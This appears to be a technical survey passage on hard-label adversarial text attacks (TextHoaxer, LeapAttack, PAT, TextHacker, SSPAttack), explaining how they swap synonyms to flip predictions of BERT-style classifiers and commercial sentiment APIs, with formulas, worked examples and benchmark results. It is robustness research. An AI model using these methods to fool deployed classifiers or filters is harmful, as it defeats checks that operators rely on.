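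The idea comes from attacks on images. HopSkipJumpAttack, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, makes many small random changes to an image at the decision boundary, checks which of them leave the label wrong, and combines the results into a direction. It can then move the image a short distance in that direction, whereas a word has at most 50 possible replacements, and possibly none of them lies in the right direction.

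The attacker measures directions among counter-fitted vectors, but the target models use different vectors. WordCNN and WordLSTM use GloVe, and BERT has its own. Two synonyms that lie in the same direction for the attacker may therefore affect the classifier quite differently.

### TextHoaxer's perturbation matrix

Let $e_i$ be the vector of the $i$-th original word and $e'_i$ the vector of the word now in its place. The perturbation matrix $P$ has one row for each word, $p_i = e'_i - e_i$, which is zero if the word is unchanged. *TextHoaxer* treats the attack as a search for the best such matrix:

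$$\min_{P} \; \underbrace{-\lambda_1 \, \mathrm{Sim}(x, x')}_{\text{semantic similarity}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i \rVert_2^2}_{\text{pair-wise perturbation}} + \underbrace{\lambda_3 \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\gamma_i|}_{\text{sparsity}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq f(x).$$

Row $i$ is $p_i = \gamma_i \rho_i$, where $\gamma_i$ is its magnitude and $\rho_i$ is its direction. The weights are $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = \lambda_3 = 0.1$, so the similarity term has the largest weight.

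The similarity term is the USE score of the whole text. With this term alone, every row could drift, including the rows of words that the random start had left unchanged, and most of the text would end up changed. The pair-wise constraint therefore penalises the squared distance between each original word and its substitute. But a squared penalty has little effect on short distances, so many words could stay slightly displaced. The sparsity constraint should move these rows towards zero, because a penalty on $|\gamma_i|$ reduces small magnitudes as strongly as large ones. Once a row is close enough to zero, the nearest word is the original.

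One iteration works as follows:

1. The attack draws a random direction $u_i$ for every word and adds half of it to the current row, which gives $v_i = p_i + \beta u_i$ with $\beta = 0.5$.
2. It turns these rows into a trial text. Starting from the original, it takes the words with the longest rows first and replaces each with the synonym nearest to $e_i + v_i$. It stops as soon as the target model's label is wrong.
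3. It compares the similarity of the trial text $x^v$ with that of the current text $x'$, and estimates a gradient for each word:

$$g_i = -\frac{\mathrm{Sim}(x, x^v) - \mathrm{Sim}(x, x')}{\beta} \, u_i.$$

4. It updates each row by $p_i \leftarrow p_i - \eta_1 (g_i + 2\lambda_2 p_i)$, with $\eta_1 = 0.3$, and then adjusts the magnitudes $\gamma_i$ separately.

Every row moves along its random direction if the trial text is closer in meaning to the original, and the opposite way if it is less close. The attack returns the most similar adversarial text it has found.

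This is a gradient of the similarity score, which the attacker can compute without querying the target model. The model's labels determine only how many words must change in the trial text. The attacker learns little more about the classifier than with HLBB, but needs fewer trials to search for a better text.

The estimate is also crude because the attack gives a single score to the random changes to all the words. If a trial improves one word and harms four others, its score counts the same way for all five changes. The attack relies on many trials to average out such errors.

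The pair-wise constraint has a steadier effect. With the published settings, it shortens each row by $0.3 \times 2 \times 0.1$, or 6%, in every iteration. If nothing else moved a row, 12 iterations would shrink it to less than half its length, and the original word would then be nearer than the substitute.

The sparsity constraint may be less effective than intended. The printed update rule pulls a magnitude toward zero less strongly as the magnitude shrinks, and stops pulling below 0.1. An ordinary penalty on $|\gamma_i|$ would keep pulling until the magnitude reached zero.

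### One candidate and a budget of 1,000 queries

On an average IMDB review, HLBB can use up to 663 queries to build its first population. TextHoaxer works on one text and gets variety from random directions instead of a population, so it can start improving that text immediately.

The authors argue that this matters because real services limit the number of queries, partly to defend against attacks. They set a budget of 1,000 queries per text for their main tests and call it relatively tight, but it is still large for some services. The LeapAttack paper notes that Microsoft's text-analysis service allowed 5,000 free requests a month, enough for five texts at 1,000 queries each.

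They compared TextHoaxer with HLBB and four soft-label attacks, which they adapted to receive only labels. The tests used 1,000 texts from each dataset. TextHoaxer had the highest similarity and the fewest changed words in all 18 combinations of dataset and target model. These are its results and HLBB's against BERT:

| Dataset | Similarity, HLBB | Similarity, TextHoaxer | Words changed, HLBB | Words changed, TextHoaxer |
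|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.625 | 0.673 | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| AG News | 0.605 | 0.632 | 17.8% | 15.8% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.687 | 0.702 | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| Yelp | 0.719 | 0.738 | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| IMDB | 0.832 | 0.847 | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| SNLI | 0.359 | 0.387 | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| MNLI, matched | 0.496 | 0.529 | 14.5% | 12.7% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.507 | 0.544 | 14.3% | 12.5% |

The improvement is consistent but small: about half a word fewer changed per review on MR, and a little under one word fewer per text on AG News and IMDB. HLBB also does poorly for an attack designed for the hard-label setting. Its similarity score on AG News is 0.605, while TextBugger, a soft-label attack run here without the scores it was designed to use, gets 0.606. A budget of 1,000 queries evidently gives HLBB's population of candidate texts little chance to develop.

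Human readers did not notice the improvement. People ranked six altered versions of each of 20 original texts by closeness of meaning. TextHoaxer and HLBB tied at an average rank of 3.39, and the worst attack averaged 3.67. The standard deviations were around 1.5, so readers barely distinguished any of the attacks. One of TextHoaxer's printed examples changes the meaning of a question, from "What is 13 as a fraction?" to "What is 13 as a percentage?"

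### LeapAttack's estimate from yes-or-no answers

*LeapAttack*, by Ye, Chen and colleagues, criticises TextHoaxer's random directions as "virtual". TextHoaxer turns a random point into a word only by looking up the nearest synonym, so it may never select some synonyms. LeapAttack samples actual synonyms and uses their difference vectors as the directions to test.

LeapAttack also estimates the direction in which the model's confidence in the wrong label, minus its confidence in the right one, grows. This difference is positive for any text that fools the model, and larger the more firmly the model is fooled. The attacker cannot see its size, because a hard label reveals only whether it is above zero.

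Each iteration has three steps:

1. **Move to the boundary.** The attack restores original words as HLBB does, but in every iteration, which brings the text close to the decision boundary. This takes the place of the repeated halving of distances by which image attacks find the boundary.
2. **Estimate a direction.** For each word that is still changed, the attack samples $k$ synonyms and tries each in turn, leaving the rest of the text alone. It records $\mu_l = 1$ if the text still fools the model and $\mu_l = -1$ if it doesn't.
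3. **Return to words.** The attack chooses the synonym that best matches the estimated direction. It then rebuilds the text from the original, putting in the new substitutes until the label is wrong.

If $h(s)$ is the vector of synonym $s$ and $w'$ is the word currently in the text, the difference vectors are $d_l = h(s_l) - h(w')$. The estimate and the new word are

$$g = \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{l=1}^{k} (\mu_l - \bar{\mu}) \, d_l, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{s} \; \cos\big(g, \, h(s) - h(w')\big),$$

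where $\bar{\mu}$ is the average of the answers. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning that it averages over random samples. The attack uses $k = 5$ and runs for 100 iterations.

The text has to be near the boundary because $\bar{\mu}$ is subtracted. Well inside the wrong-label region, all five synonyms would keep the label wrong, so every $\mu_l$ would equal the average and $g$ would be zero. The answers are informative only if some synonyms change the label and others don't.

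LeapAttack uses similarity only to order the words it restores and to choose the final text, not to set the direction. It therefore looks for words that fool the model more firmly, even though the text already fools it. This probably helps in the next iteration, when a more effective substitute allows the attack to restore other words.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose LeapAttack is working on "smirking", one of the two changed words left in the invented film review, and word vectors have only two dimensions instead of hundreds. The positions below are measured from "smirking" at (0, 0). The attack samples the first five synonyms and leaves the last two untested.

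| Synonym | Position | Label with this word | $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| leering | (−3, 1) | negative | 1 |
| sniggering | (−2, 1) | negative | 1 |
| simpering | (−1, −2) | negative | 1 |
| grinning | (4, 1) | positive | −1 |
| laughing | (6, −1) | positive | −1 |
| sneering | (−5, 1) | not tested | |
| beaming | (1, 2) | not tested | |

The average answer is $(3 - 2)/5 = 0.2$. Subtracting it gives weights of 0.8 for the words that kept the label wrong and −1.2 for the other two. After division by $k - 1 = 4$, these become 0.2 and −0.3. The positions in the first group add up to (−6, 0) and those in the second to (10, 0), so

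$$g = 0.2 \times (-6, 0) - 0.3 \times (10, 0) = (-4.2, \, 0).$$

The direction points left, away from "grinning" and "laughing". Of all the synonyms, "sneering" matches it best, with a cosine of 0.98 compared with 0.95 for "leering", so the attack has found a promising word without testing it.

If "sneering" pushes the review far enough into the wrong class, the attack may be able to restore "wonderful", leaving one changed word instead of two: "the actors are wonderful and the final scene left me sneering all the way home". This would lower the perturbation rate from 10% to 5%, though "sneering" is farther in meaning from "smiling" than "smirking" is.

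### What PAT changes

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PAT*, argue that converting a direction back to a word introduces an unavoidable error. In their example, two synonyms both fool the model. One fits the estimated direction better, but the other would be the better substitute because it lies closer to the decision boundary. They use "geometry-aware" to mean that the attack should choose words by their distance from the boundary. They assume that an adversarial text close to the boundary differs less in meaning from the original.

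Like LeapAttack, PAT samples five synonyms for a changed word and queries the model with each. The average of the vectors of the synonyms that keep the label wrong is the adversarial prototype, $c_A$, and the average for the other synonyms is the non-adversarial prototype, $c_N$. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two names, but its formulas fit these definitions.) If all five answers agree, PAT leaves the word as it is.

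The estimated boundary runs halfway between the prototypes. PAT considers every synonym on the adversarial side, including those it hasn't tested, and measures how far each lies from $c_N$ along the line between the two prototypes:

$$d(s) = \lVert h(s) - c_N \rVert \; \big| \cos\big(h(s) - c_N, \; c_A - c_N\big) \big|.$$

PAT tries the synonyms from smallest distance to largest and keeps the first that leaves the label wrong. In the worked example, the prototypes are at (−2, 0) and (5, 0), so the boundary crosses the line between them at x = 1.5. The distance is 4 for "beaming", 5 for "smirking" and 10 for "sneering". PAT tries "beaming" first, while LeapAttack goes to "sneering".

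Ye and colleagues present prototypes as an alternative to estimated gradients, but with the same samples the two are nearly the same thing. If $a$ of the $k$ synonyms keep the label wrong and $b$ don't, LeapAttack's formula simplifies to

$$g = \frac{2ab}{k(k-1)} \, (c_A - c_N).$$

LeapAttack's direction is therefore the same as that of the line between PAT's prototypes. In the example, the fraction is 0.6 and the difference is (−7, 0), so their product is again (−4.2, 0). PAT gets the same information from the same queries but uses it to make the smallest sufficient move, whereas LeapAttack picks the synonym that best fits the direction, regardless of distance.

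The assumption that links the boundary to meaning is harder to defend. The paper itself states that whether a model gives two texts similar predictions is independent of whether they mean similar things. Also, $d(s)$ measures distance along only one line, so a synonym can rank first even if it is far from the original word in every other dimension.

PAT nevertheless works better than choosing the synonym closest to the original word. When Ye and colleagues replaced the prototype step with that rule in a test on AG News with WordCNN, similarity for the whole text fell from 0.816 to 0.688, and the share of words changed rose from 7.9% to 14.5%. Picking synonyms at random did better than picking the closest, with 0.709 and 13.1%. This is probably because the closest synonyms seldom keep the label wrong, so the attack can restore fewer of the other words.

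### Results when each attack runs to convergence

The LeapAttack and PAT papers mainly compare attacks after each has stopped improving, rather than after the same number of queries. They use the same 1,000 texts per dataset and the same random start. This start reduces BERT's accuracy to between 0.1% and 5.2% on the five classification datasets, whichever attack follows. Each cell below gives similarity, the share of words changed, and the number of queries to convergence. The figures come from the PAT paper.

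| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.648, 13.4%, 1,905 | 0.673, 11.8%, 800 | 0.680, 10.4%, 750 | 0.690, 10.4%, 750 |
| AG News | 0.689, 12.8%, 7,137 | 0.638, 15.7%, 1,400 | 0.699, 10.9%, 2,572 | 0.724, 9.7%, 2,607 |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.716, 5.9%, 6,263 | 0.709, 6.7%, 1,500 | 0.720, 4.9%, 1,812 | 0.743, 4.4%, 1,932 |
| Yelp | 0.784, 7.1%, 10,431 | 0.746, 9.3%, 1,381 | 0.805, 6.0%, 2,908 | 0.829, 5.2%, 3,360 |
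| IMDB | 0.875, 3.3%, 10,004 | 0.853, 4.9%, 1,416 | 0.893, 2.9%, 2,795 | 0.907, 2.3%, 3,354 |

HLBB's query counts average 7,148, close to the 7,006 in the TextLeak paper. With that many queries, HLBB beats TextHoaxer on every dataset except MR, so TextHoaxer's advantage is limited to small query budgets. TextHoaxer's gains level off early. On AG News, 400 queries beyond the first 1,000 raised its similarity only from 0.632 to 0.638.

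LeapAttack outperformed HLBB with 28% to 39% as many queries. It did better than TextHoaxer in most comparisons made at the point where TextHoaxer converged. On AG News with 1,400 queries, LeapAttack reached a similarity of 0.688 and changed 12.4% of the words, compared with 0.638 and 15.7% for TextHoaxer. LeapAttack's similarity was lower only on Yahoo Answers, at 0.704 compared with 0.709.

On the entailment datasets, LeapAttack changed fewer words than TextHoaxer but had lower similarity on all three test sets. On SNLI, similarity was 0.362 for LeapAttack, 0.389 for TextHoaxer and 0.366 for HLBB. TextHoaxer's search direction is based only on similarity, which LeapAttack does not use to set its direction. This difference could explain LeapAttack's lower scores, since the choice of synonym matters most in short texts.

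Ye and colleagues also attacked versions of WordCNN and WordLSTM that had been trained with a method called HotFlip to resist adversarial texts. The training gave little protection. On AG News, LeapAttack still cut WordCNN's accuracy from 92.4% to 6.1%, and it changed 6.8% of the words, compared with 9.0% against the ordinary model.

PAT beat LeapAttack on both quality measures in all 15 combinations of five datasets and three models. On average, it changed about half a word fewer per story on AG News and a little over one word fewer per review on IMDB. PAT used 16% more queries than LeapAttack on Yelp and 20% more on IMDB, but the paper's curves show that it was generally ahead at equal query counts too. The paper reports no tests on entailment.

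The PAT paper also reports a small test on commercial services, with 100 short film reviews for each. Google's accuracy fell from 74% to 0%, Amazon's from 69% to 1% and Microsoft's from 71% to 6%, with 10% to 11% of the words changed. In one case, Amazon's service labelled a complaint about a dull character as positive after the attack changed "central character" to "vital persona".

### Do gradient estimates waste queries?

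Two later papers argue that these attacks use queries on unreliable estimates. *SSPAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) says this of TextHoaxer, because good replacements are hard to find quickly among discrete words and because TextHoaxer samples its directions at random. The HQA-Attack paper, by Liu and colleagues, extends the objection to LeapAttack. The critics know these methods well, since Ma co-authored both critical papers and Han Liu, their first author, also worked on PAT.

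Their main evidence is that their own attacks produce better texts. On IMDB with WordLSTM, SSPAttack had higher similarity and fewer changed words than TextHoaxer at every budget from 100 to 1,000 queries. At 1,000 queries, HQA-Attack did better than both TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, and LeapAttack did worse than TextHoaxer in most tests. But SSPAttack and HQA-Attack differ from the earlier attacks in several ways, so their scores don't show that inaccurate gradient estimates caused the earlier attacks' worse results. Neither paper measures how accurate the estimates are, though the researchers had the target models and could have checked whether a suggested word raised the model's confidence in the wrong label.

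Results in the earlier papers suggest that the estimates contain useful information. When Ye and colleagues replaced LeapAttack's estimated direction with a random choice of synonym, similarity on AG News with WordCNN fell from 0.789 to 0.705. When they removed the step that moves the text to the boundary, similarity fell to 0.699, which they attribute to inaccurate gradients. This second test is less informative because the step also restores original words, so removing it would lower similarity even if the gradients were perfect.

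Taking more samples hardly improved the attacks, even though it should make their estimates more accurate, so sampling error probably isn't what limits them. Raising $k$ from 3 to 10 changed LeapAttack's similarity against WordLSTM by no more than 0.008 on any dataset, and PAT was similarly insensitive. The result does support the complaint about wasted queries, because three samples worked about as well as the usual five. With five words still changed, LeapAttack's estimates take 25 queries per iteration, so a budget of 1,000 would cover at most 40 of its 100 iterations even if nothing else needed a query.

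The best evidence for the objection comes from comparing two tests in the HQA-Attack paper. In one, Liu and colleagues gave LeapAttack their procedure for restoring original words. In the other, they kept that procedure in HQA-Attack but replaced its final optimisation with a random choice among synonyms that keep the label wrong. On AG News with WordCNN, the random version of HQA-Attack reached a similarity of 0.793, compared with 0.748 for LeapAttack, and it also had higher similarity on the other four datasets. The two attacks differ in other details, but with around 1,000 queries, checking that a random synonym works seems at least as useful as estimating a gradient. The full HQA-Attack does estimate a direction, but it uses similarity scores, which require no queries.

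In a different criticism, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that existing attacks search too greedily, settling one position after another and leaving fewer and fewer to change. This is true of LeapAttack and PAT, which never change a word again after restoring it and so can miss a better combination of changes that includes that word. The criticism fits TextHoaxer less well, because its random directions apply to every word in the text and can change a restored word again.

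## TextHacker: learning which words matter (2022)

TextHacker, which Yu and colleagues published in December 2022, records what happened to the label each time it changed a word, and uses this record to decide which words to change next. LeapAttack and PAT use each batch of outputs from the target model only once, to choose a synonym.

### Where labels become informative

Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, trained an attack to find the important words by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it gets. When the attack can see the model's confidence scores, the reward for changing a word is the drop in the correct label's score. When it can see only labels, every change that fails to flip the label gets the same reward of −1, so the attack can't distinguish useful changes from useless ones. Zang and colleagues expected this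 label-only version to do poorly, so they first trained it on a substitute model whose scores they could see. It then beat all three label-only attacks they compared it with.

Yu and colleagues wanted to learn how important each word is from labels alone, without a substitute model. Changing words in an adversarial text, one that already fools the model, flips the label much more often than changing words in an ordinary text. An attack that starts from an adversarial text can therefore get useful information from many of its queries.

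The TextHacker paper cites *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2019) for this observation. That paper describes a defence that two of the TextHacker researchers helped develop. The defence gives all the words in a cluster of synonyms the same code before the text reaches the model, so swapping one for another doesn't change the model's input.

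Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, measured the effect more directly. They took 1,000 AG News stories that WordCNN labelled correctly, made adversarial versions with TextFooler, and hid random words in both sets. With 40% of the words hidden, WordCNN correctly labelled over 90% of the ordinary stories and half of the adversarial ones. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than hiding them. The paper's explanation is that the substitutes in an adversarial text work together, so disturbing some of them can undo the whole attack.

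However, TextFooler's texts probably lie just past the decision boundary, while a random starting text may lie much deeper in the wrong class. TextHacker's early queries may therefore be less informative than this experiment suggests.

### The weight table

After a random start, TextHacker creates a weight table $W$, with one row for each word of the text and one column for each word allowed in that position (the original and its four nearest synonyms). All weights start at zero for each new text, so the attack carries nothing over from earlier texts. The weight of a position is the sum of its row, $W_i = \sum_j W_{i,j}$.

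A local search step changes up to five words and asks the model for one label. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new text. Otherwise it goes back to the old one. In both cases it updates the table by two rules:

1. **Words.** A new word gains weight if the text still fools the model, and loses weight if it doesn't.
2. **Positions.** A position loses weight if the text still fools the model, because the change there evidently mattered little. It gains weight if the correct label returns.

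The rules pull in opposite directions, since the new word's weight is part of the position's total. Yu and colleagues solve this by giving the old word twice the reward $r$, with the opposite sign:

| Label after the change | New word | Old word | Position total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still wrong | $+r$ | $-2r$ | $-r$ |
| Correct again | $-r$ | $+2r$ | $+r$ |

If both words changed by $r$, the two would cancel out and the position's total would never move.

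The weights affect the next step in two places. The attack picks positions from among the words that currently differ from the original, with probability $p_i$. At each one it either restores the original word or draws a word from the table with probability $q_{i,j}$, apparently with an equal chance of doing either:

$$p_i = \frac{1 - \sigma(W_i)}{\sum_k \big[1 - \sigma(W_k)\big]}, \qquad q_{i,j} = \frac{\sigma(W_{i,j})}{\sum_l \sigma(W_{i,l})}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

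Positions with low weights are thus more likely to change, and words with high weights are more likely to be inserted. The function $\sigma$ turns any weight into a number between 0 and 1, which keeps a few extreme weights from dominating the search. Yu and colleagues added it because their update rules are coarse. When a step changes five words, all five positions get the same reward, even if only one of the changes restored the correct label.

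### One update by hand

The starting text for the invented film review is "The plot is skinny, but the performers are wondrous and the closing scene left me smirking all the way home." TextHacker sets $r = 0.5$. To keep the arithmetic short, each step in this example changes only one word.

The attack first restores "actors", and the label stays negative. It then restores "smiling", and the label returns to positive.

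| Change | Label | Weight of new word | Weight of old word | Position total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "performers" to "actors" | negative | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.5 |
| "smirking" to "smiling" | positive | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.5 |

The attack keeps "actors" but goes back to "smirking". Four words still differ from the original. Before the second step, each had a 25% chance of being picked next. Now "smirking" has a 20% chance and the other three have 27% each. If the attack picks "smirking" and draws from the table, it has a 28% chance of drawing "smirking" again, 19% for each of the three untested synonyms, and 14% for "smiling".

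One update changes the odds only slightly, but updates accumulate. After four such results, a position's total is 2, and the attack picks it about a quarter as often as a position it has never tested. Yu and colleagues list $r = 1$ instead in their conference slides, which would double every update.

### Recombination and the population

TextHacker maintains a population of four adversarial texts. In each generation it makes two more by recombination, which takes two texts at random and chooses each word from one or the other according to the weights. Each of the six then goes through eight local search steps, and the four fittest survive. Since each step takes one query, a generation takes about 48 queries, and a budget of 2,000 allows around 40 generations.

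Recombination can help when local search gets stuck. Local search never picks a word that has already been restored in a text, the limitation that Guo and colleagues criticise in earlier attacks. But if another text in the population still has that word changed, recombination can bring the change back.

The fitness of a text is 1 minus its perturbation rate if it fools the model, and 0 otherwise. Fitness does not depend on similarity, so if "wondrous" and "marvellous" both keep the label wrong, TextHacker does not favour the one closer in meaning to "wonderful".

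### Results

Yu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 texts from each dataset and averaged the results of five runs. They allowed 2,000 queries for classification and 500 for entailment, and kept HLBB's 25% limit on changed words. These are the results against BERT, with the success rate followed by the share of words changed:

| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | TextHacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 65.8%, 11.4% | 67.1%, 11.1% | 73.1%, 11.4% |
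| AG News | 54.7%, 13.4% | 52.0%, 12.8% | 63.2%, 11.9% |
| Yahoo Answers | 82.0%, 7.7% | 83.1%, 7.6% | 87.2%, 6.3% |
| Yelp | 57.1%, 8.2% | 58.3%, 8.5% | 63.2%, 6.7% |
| IMDB | 77.0%, 4.8% | 78.8%, 5.1% | 81.5%, 3.4% |
| SNLI | 57.2%, 14.0% | 61.0%, 14.1% | 70.3%, 15.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 58.3%, 12.2% | 64.0%, 12.4% | 68.3%, 12.8% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 58.6%, 11.8% | 63.8%, 12.0% | 69.0%, 12.4% |

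TextHacker had a higher success rate than both rivals here and in all ten tests on WordCNN and WordLSTM. It changed fewer words in the longer texts. In an average IMDB review, it changed about seven, compared with ten for HLBB and 11 for TextHoaxer. On MR it changed slightly more words than TextHoaxer, and on the entailment datasets it changed the most of the three. This may be because a short text has few positions to learn about, and 500 queries allow only about ten generations. TextHacker's averages also include some harder texts on which the others failed, and these may need more changes.

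The paper's comparison includes two soft-label attacks, PSO and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues, but not LeapAttack, which was published the same year. PSO had a higher success rate than TextHacker on all three entailment test sets and on MR with BERT and WordCNN, but a much lower one on most of the longer texts.

These comparisons depend heavily on population size. On IMDB with BERT, the genetic attack succeeded on 50.9% of the texts in the main results. With a population of four, it succeeded on 88.2%, more than TextHacker, and changed 9.4% of the words. TextHacker's advantage over HLBB also shrinks when both use HLBB's usual population of 30, with TextHacker changing 4.7% of the words and HLBB 4.8%. With 30 texts to improve, 2,000 queries may be too few for the weights to make much difference.

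### What the learning adds

Yu and colleagues tested which parts of the attack matter by removing or replacing them one at a time, again on IMDB with BERT and 2,000 queries.

| Version | Success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 81.5% | 3.4% |
| Without the weight table | 79.6% | 6.2% |
| Weight table, without local search or recombination | 22.4% | 11.9% |
| Random synonyms instead of local search | 80.2% | 5.3% |
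| Always restoring the original word instead of local search | 81.0% | 5.3% |
| HLBB's mutation instead of local search | 79.1% | 6.1% |
| HLBB's crossover instead of recombination | 81.3% | 3.7% |

When random synonyms replaced local search, the attack still succeeded on 80.2% of the texts but changed about 11 words per review instead of seven. Removing the weight table had a similar effect, so the learned weights mainly reduce the number of edits. They explain little of TextHacker's lead over HLBB in success rate, because the attack still beat HLBB's 77.0% without them. The random start may explain more, because unlike HLBB's, it can change words throughout the text, and TextHacker tries again if the label hasn't flipped.

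The table is of little use without a good search. With only the table, attacks on most texts probably failed because more than a quarter of the words were still changed. Recombination contributes much less than local search, since replacing it with HLBB's unweighted crossover raised the share of words changed by only 0.3 points.

The researchers also chose the population size, the number of words per step and the number of steps by testing on IMDB with BERT. This may inflate the attack's results there, including those in the ablations. They used the same settings on the other datasets, so those results are a fairer test.

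It is less clear whether the weights match what the model relies on. For four texts, the paper compares the weights by eye with word importance calculated from BERT's confidence scores, and finds that they agree on the most important words. The researchers had access to BERT's scores and thousands of attacked texts, so they could have measured the agreement across a whole dataset.

The 2026 attack of Guo and colleagues gives better evidence that label flips are worth recording. It counts how often a change at each position produces a text that fools the model. In a test on MR with BERT, with at most 100 queries, using these counts raised the share of adversarial texts among the candidates sent to the model from 21.8% to 28.8%, and lowered the share of words changed from 16.6% to 14.0%. When a change leaves the label wrong, this attack raises the position's importance score while TextHacker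 lowers it, but both then become more likely to make further changes there.

### Fewer changes but lower similarity

TextHacker changed the fewest words on IMDB, but its texts had a lower USE similarity (0.823) than those of HLBB (0.849) and TextHoaxer (0.858). Yu and colleagues say that HLBB and TextHoaxer optimise this score during the attack, and that computing it is slow. In a small test on Amazon's sentiment service, TextHacker took 5.7 minutes per text, HLBB 8.7 and TextHoaxer 9.3.

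TextHacker also argues that quality depends on more than similarity, and here its attack did slightly better. It increased grammatical errors by 0.4%, compared with 0.6% for both TextHoaxer and HLBB. Twenty volunteers also judged altered versions of 20 short movie reviews. They gave TextHacker's versions the original label 84.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for TextHoaxer and 79.0% for HLBB, and rated TextHacker's versions closest to the originals. With only 20 reviews, these differences could easily be chance.

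The number of words changed can be a poor guide to the quality of the altered text. In one printed example, a news story about a phone virus, TextHacker changed four words and each of its rivals changed five. But TextHacker replaced "Skulls" with "Frantz", "security" with "insurance", "trojan" with "troy" and "infects" with "injury".

### Later tests with tighter limits

TextHacker no longer consistently beat HLBB and TextHoaxer when the query budget was smaller. In *LimeAttack*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) allowed 100 queries, 50 synonyms per word and changes to at most 10% of the words. On MR with BERT, TextHacker succeeded on 26.5% of the texts, HLBB on 26.6% and TextHoaxer on 27.0%. TextHacker still led both on MR with WordCNN and WordLSTM, but it had the lowest success rate of all the attacks on the three entailment test sets. It also tended to change more words. On AG News with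 WordCNN, for example, it changed 6.2% of the words and HLBB changed 3.3%.

The attack has little chance to learn under these conditions. At its published settings, 100 queries cover about two generations. With 50 synonyms per word, the table for a 20-word review can have 1,020 weights, and each query updates at most ten of them.

Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026), in *OASIS*, allowed 1,000 queries and changes to at most 10% of the words. They also required a similarity of at least 0.9, which puts an attack that doesn't account for similarity at a disadvantage. TextHacker succeeded on 65.1% of Yelp reviews against WordCNN, but on only 9.8% of AG News stories against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The AG News result was the lowest of any attack they tested on that dataset and model.

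Even so, TextHacker may be useful as a fallback. Chen and colleagues searched for the best sequence of three attacks, with each attack run on the texts where the earlier ones had failed. The search selected HQA-Attack, then VIWHard (which uses a language model to find important words), then TextHacker. They argue that a weaker attack can add more than a strong one if it succeeds on different texts. On SST-2, a dataset of short film-review sentences, this sequence fooled WordCNN on 52.3% of the texts, compared with 36.5% for HQA-Attack alone. Against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model, the gain over HQA-Attack was between 0.7 and 4.5 points, depending on the dataset. The paper doesn't separate TextHacker's share of these gains from VIWHard's.

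## SSPAttack and HQA-Attack: putting original words back (2023)

TextHacker records past labels to decide where to search next. SSPAttack and HQA-Attack use each label only to check whether the model still misclassifies a text. They restore as many original words as they can, look for closer synonyms for the rest, and repeat. Han Liu of Dalian University of Technology led both papers, and everyone who worked on HQA-Attack had also worked on SSPAttack.

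### SSPAttack's anchor synonym

SSPAttack, short for "simple and sweet paradigm", begins with the usual random start. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the attack then repeats five steps:

1. **Remove unnecessary replacements.** The attack runs HLBB's restoring step, but in every cycle instead of only once.
2. **Fix an order.** It draws a random order for the words that are still changed.
3. **Find an anchor synonym.** For the first word in the order, it samples five synonyms and tries each in the current text. The anchor is the one closest in meaning to the original word among those that keep the label wrong.
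4. **Move towards the original word.** The attack considers only synonyms that are closer to the anchor than to the original word. It tries them in order of similarity to the original word, starting with the most similar, and keeps the first that leaves the label wrong.
5. **Rebuild the text.** It puts the new substitute into a fresh copy of the original text. If the copy fools the model, the cycle ends, and all the words it hasn't reached get their original form back. Otherwise the attack goes on to the next word.

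The search in step 4 goes no further than the anchor, because the anchor always passes the filter and is already known to keep the label wrong. The printed algorithm differs slightly from the description in that it uses the first sampled synonym that works, not the closest one, as the anchor.

In step 2, the chance that position $i$ comes first is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(d_i)}{\sum_j \exp(d_j)}, \qquad d_i = \lVert v_{w'_i} - v_{w_i} \rVert_2^2,$$

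where $v_{w_i}$ and $v_{w'_i}$ are the counter-fitted vectors of the original word and its current substitute. Substitutes that are far from their originals therefore tend to come early. This order affects which words end up changed, because the rebuilding stops as soon as the label is wrong.

The two-dimensional example from LeapAttack shows how the filter works. "Smirking" is at (0, 0). Suppose the original word, "smiling", is at (3, 2). Of the five sampled synonyms, "leering", "sniggering" and "simpering" keep the review's label negative. "Sniggering", at (−2, 1), is the closest of the three to "smiling", so it becomes the anchor.

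"Grinning", at (4, 1), is much closer to "smiling" than to the anchor, so SSPAttack skips it. This saves a query, because "grinning" would bring back the positive label. But SSPAttack also skips "beaming", at (1, 2), because it is 2.0 from "smiling" and 3.2 from the anchor. "Beaming" would have kept the label negative, and it is a better substitute than "smirking", which SSPAttack keeps.

### SSPAttack's results

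Liu and colleagues tested SSPAttack on 1,000 texts from each of the usual eight test sets. It had the highest similarity and the fewest changed words in all 18 combinations of test set and target model. These are the results on BERT, with similarity followed by the share of words changed:

| Dataset | HLBB | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 0.646, 13.3% | 0.671, 11.9% | 0.735, 10.6% |
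| AG News | 0.687, 13.3% | 0.639, 15.4% | 0.734, 10.1% |
| Yahoo Answers | 0.713, 6.0% | 0.703, 6.9% | 0.773, 4.6% |
| Yelp | 0.783, 7.0% | 0.740, 9.4% | 0.837, 5.3% |
| IMDB | 0.869, 3.4% | 0.849, 4.9% | 0.909, 2.5% |
| SNLI | 0.354, 18.5% | 0.376, 16.7% | 0.540, 15.9% |
| MNLI, matched | 0.501, 14.4% | 0.529, 12.8% | 0.640, 12.2% |
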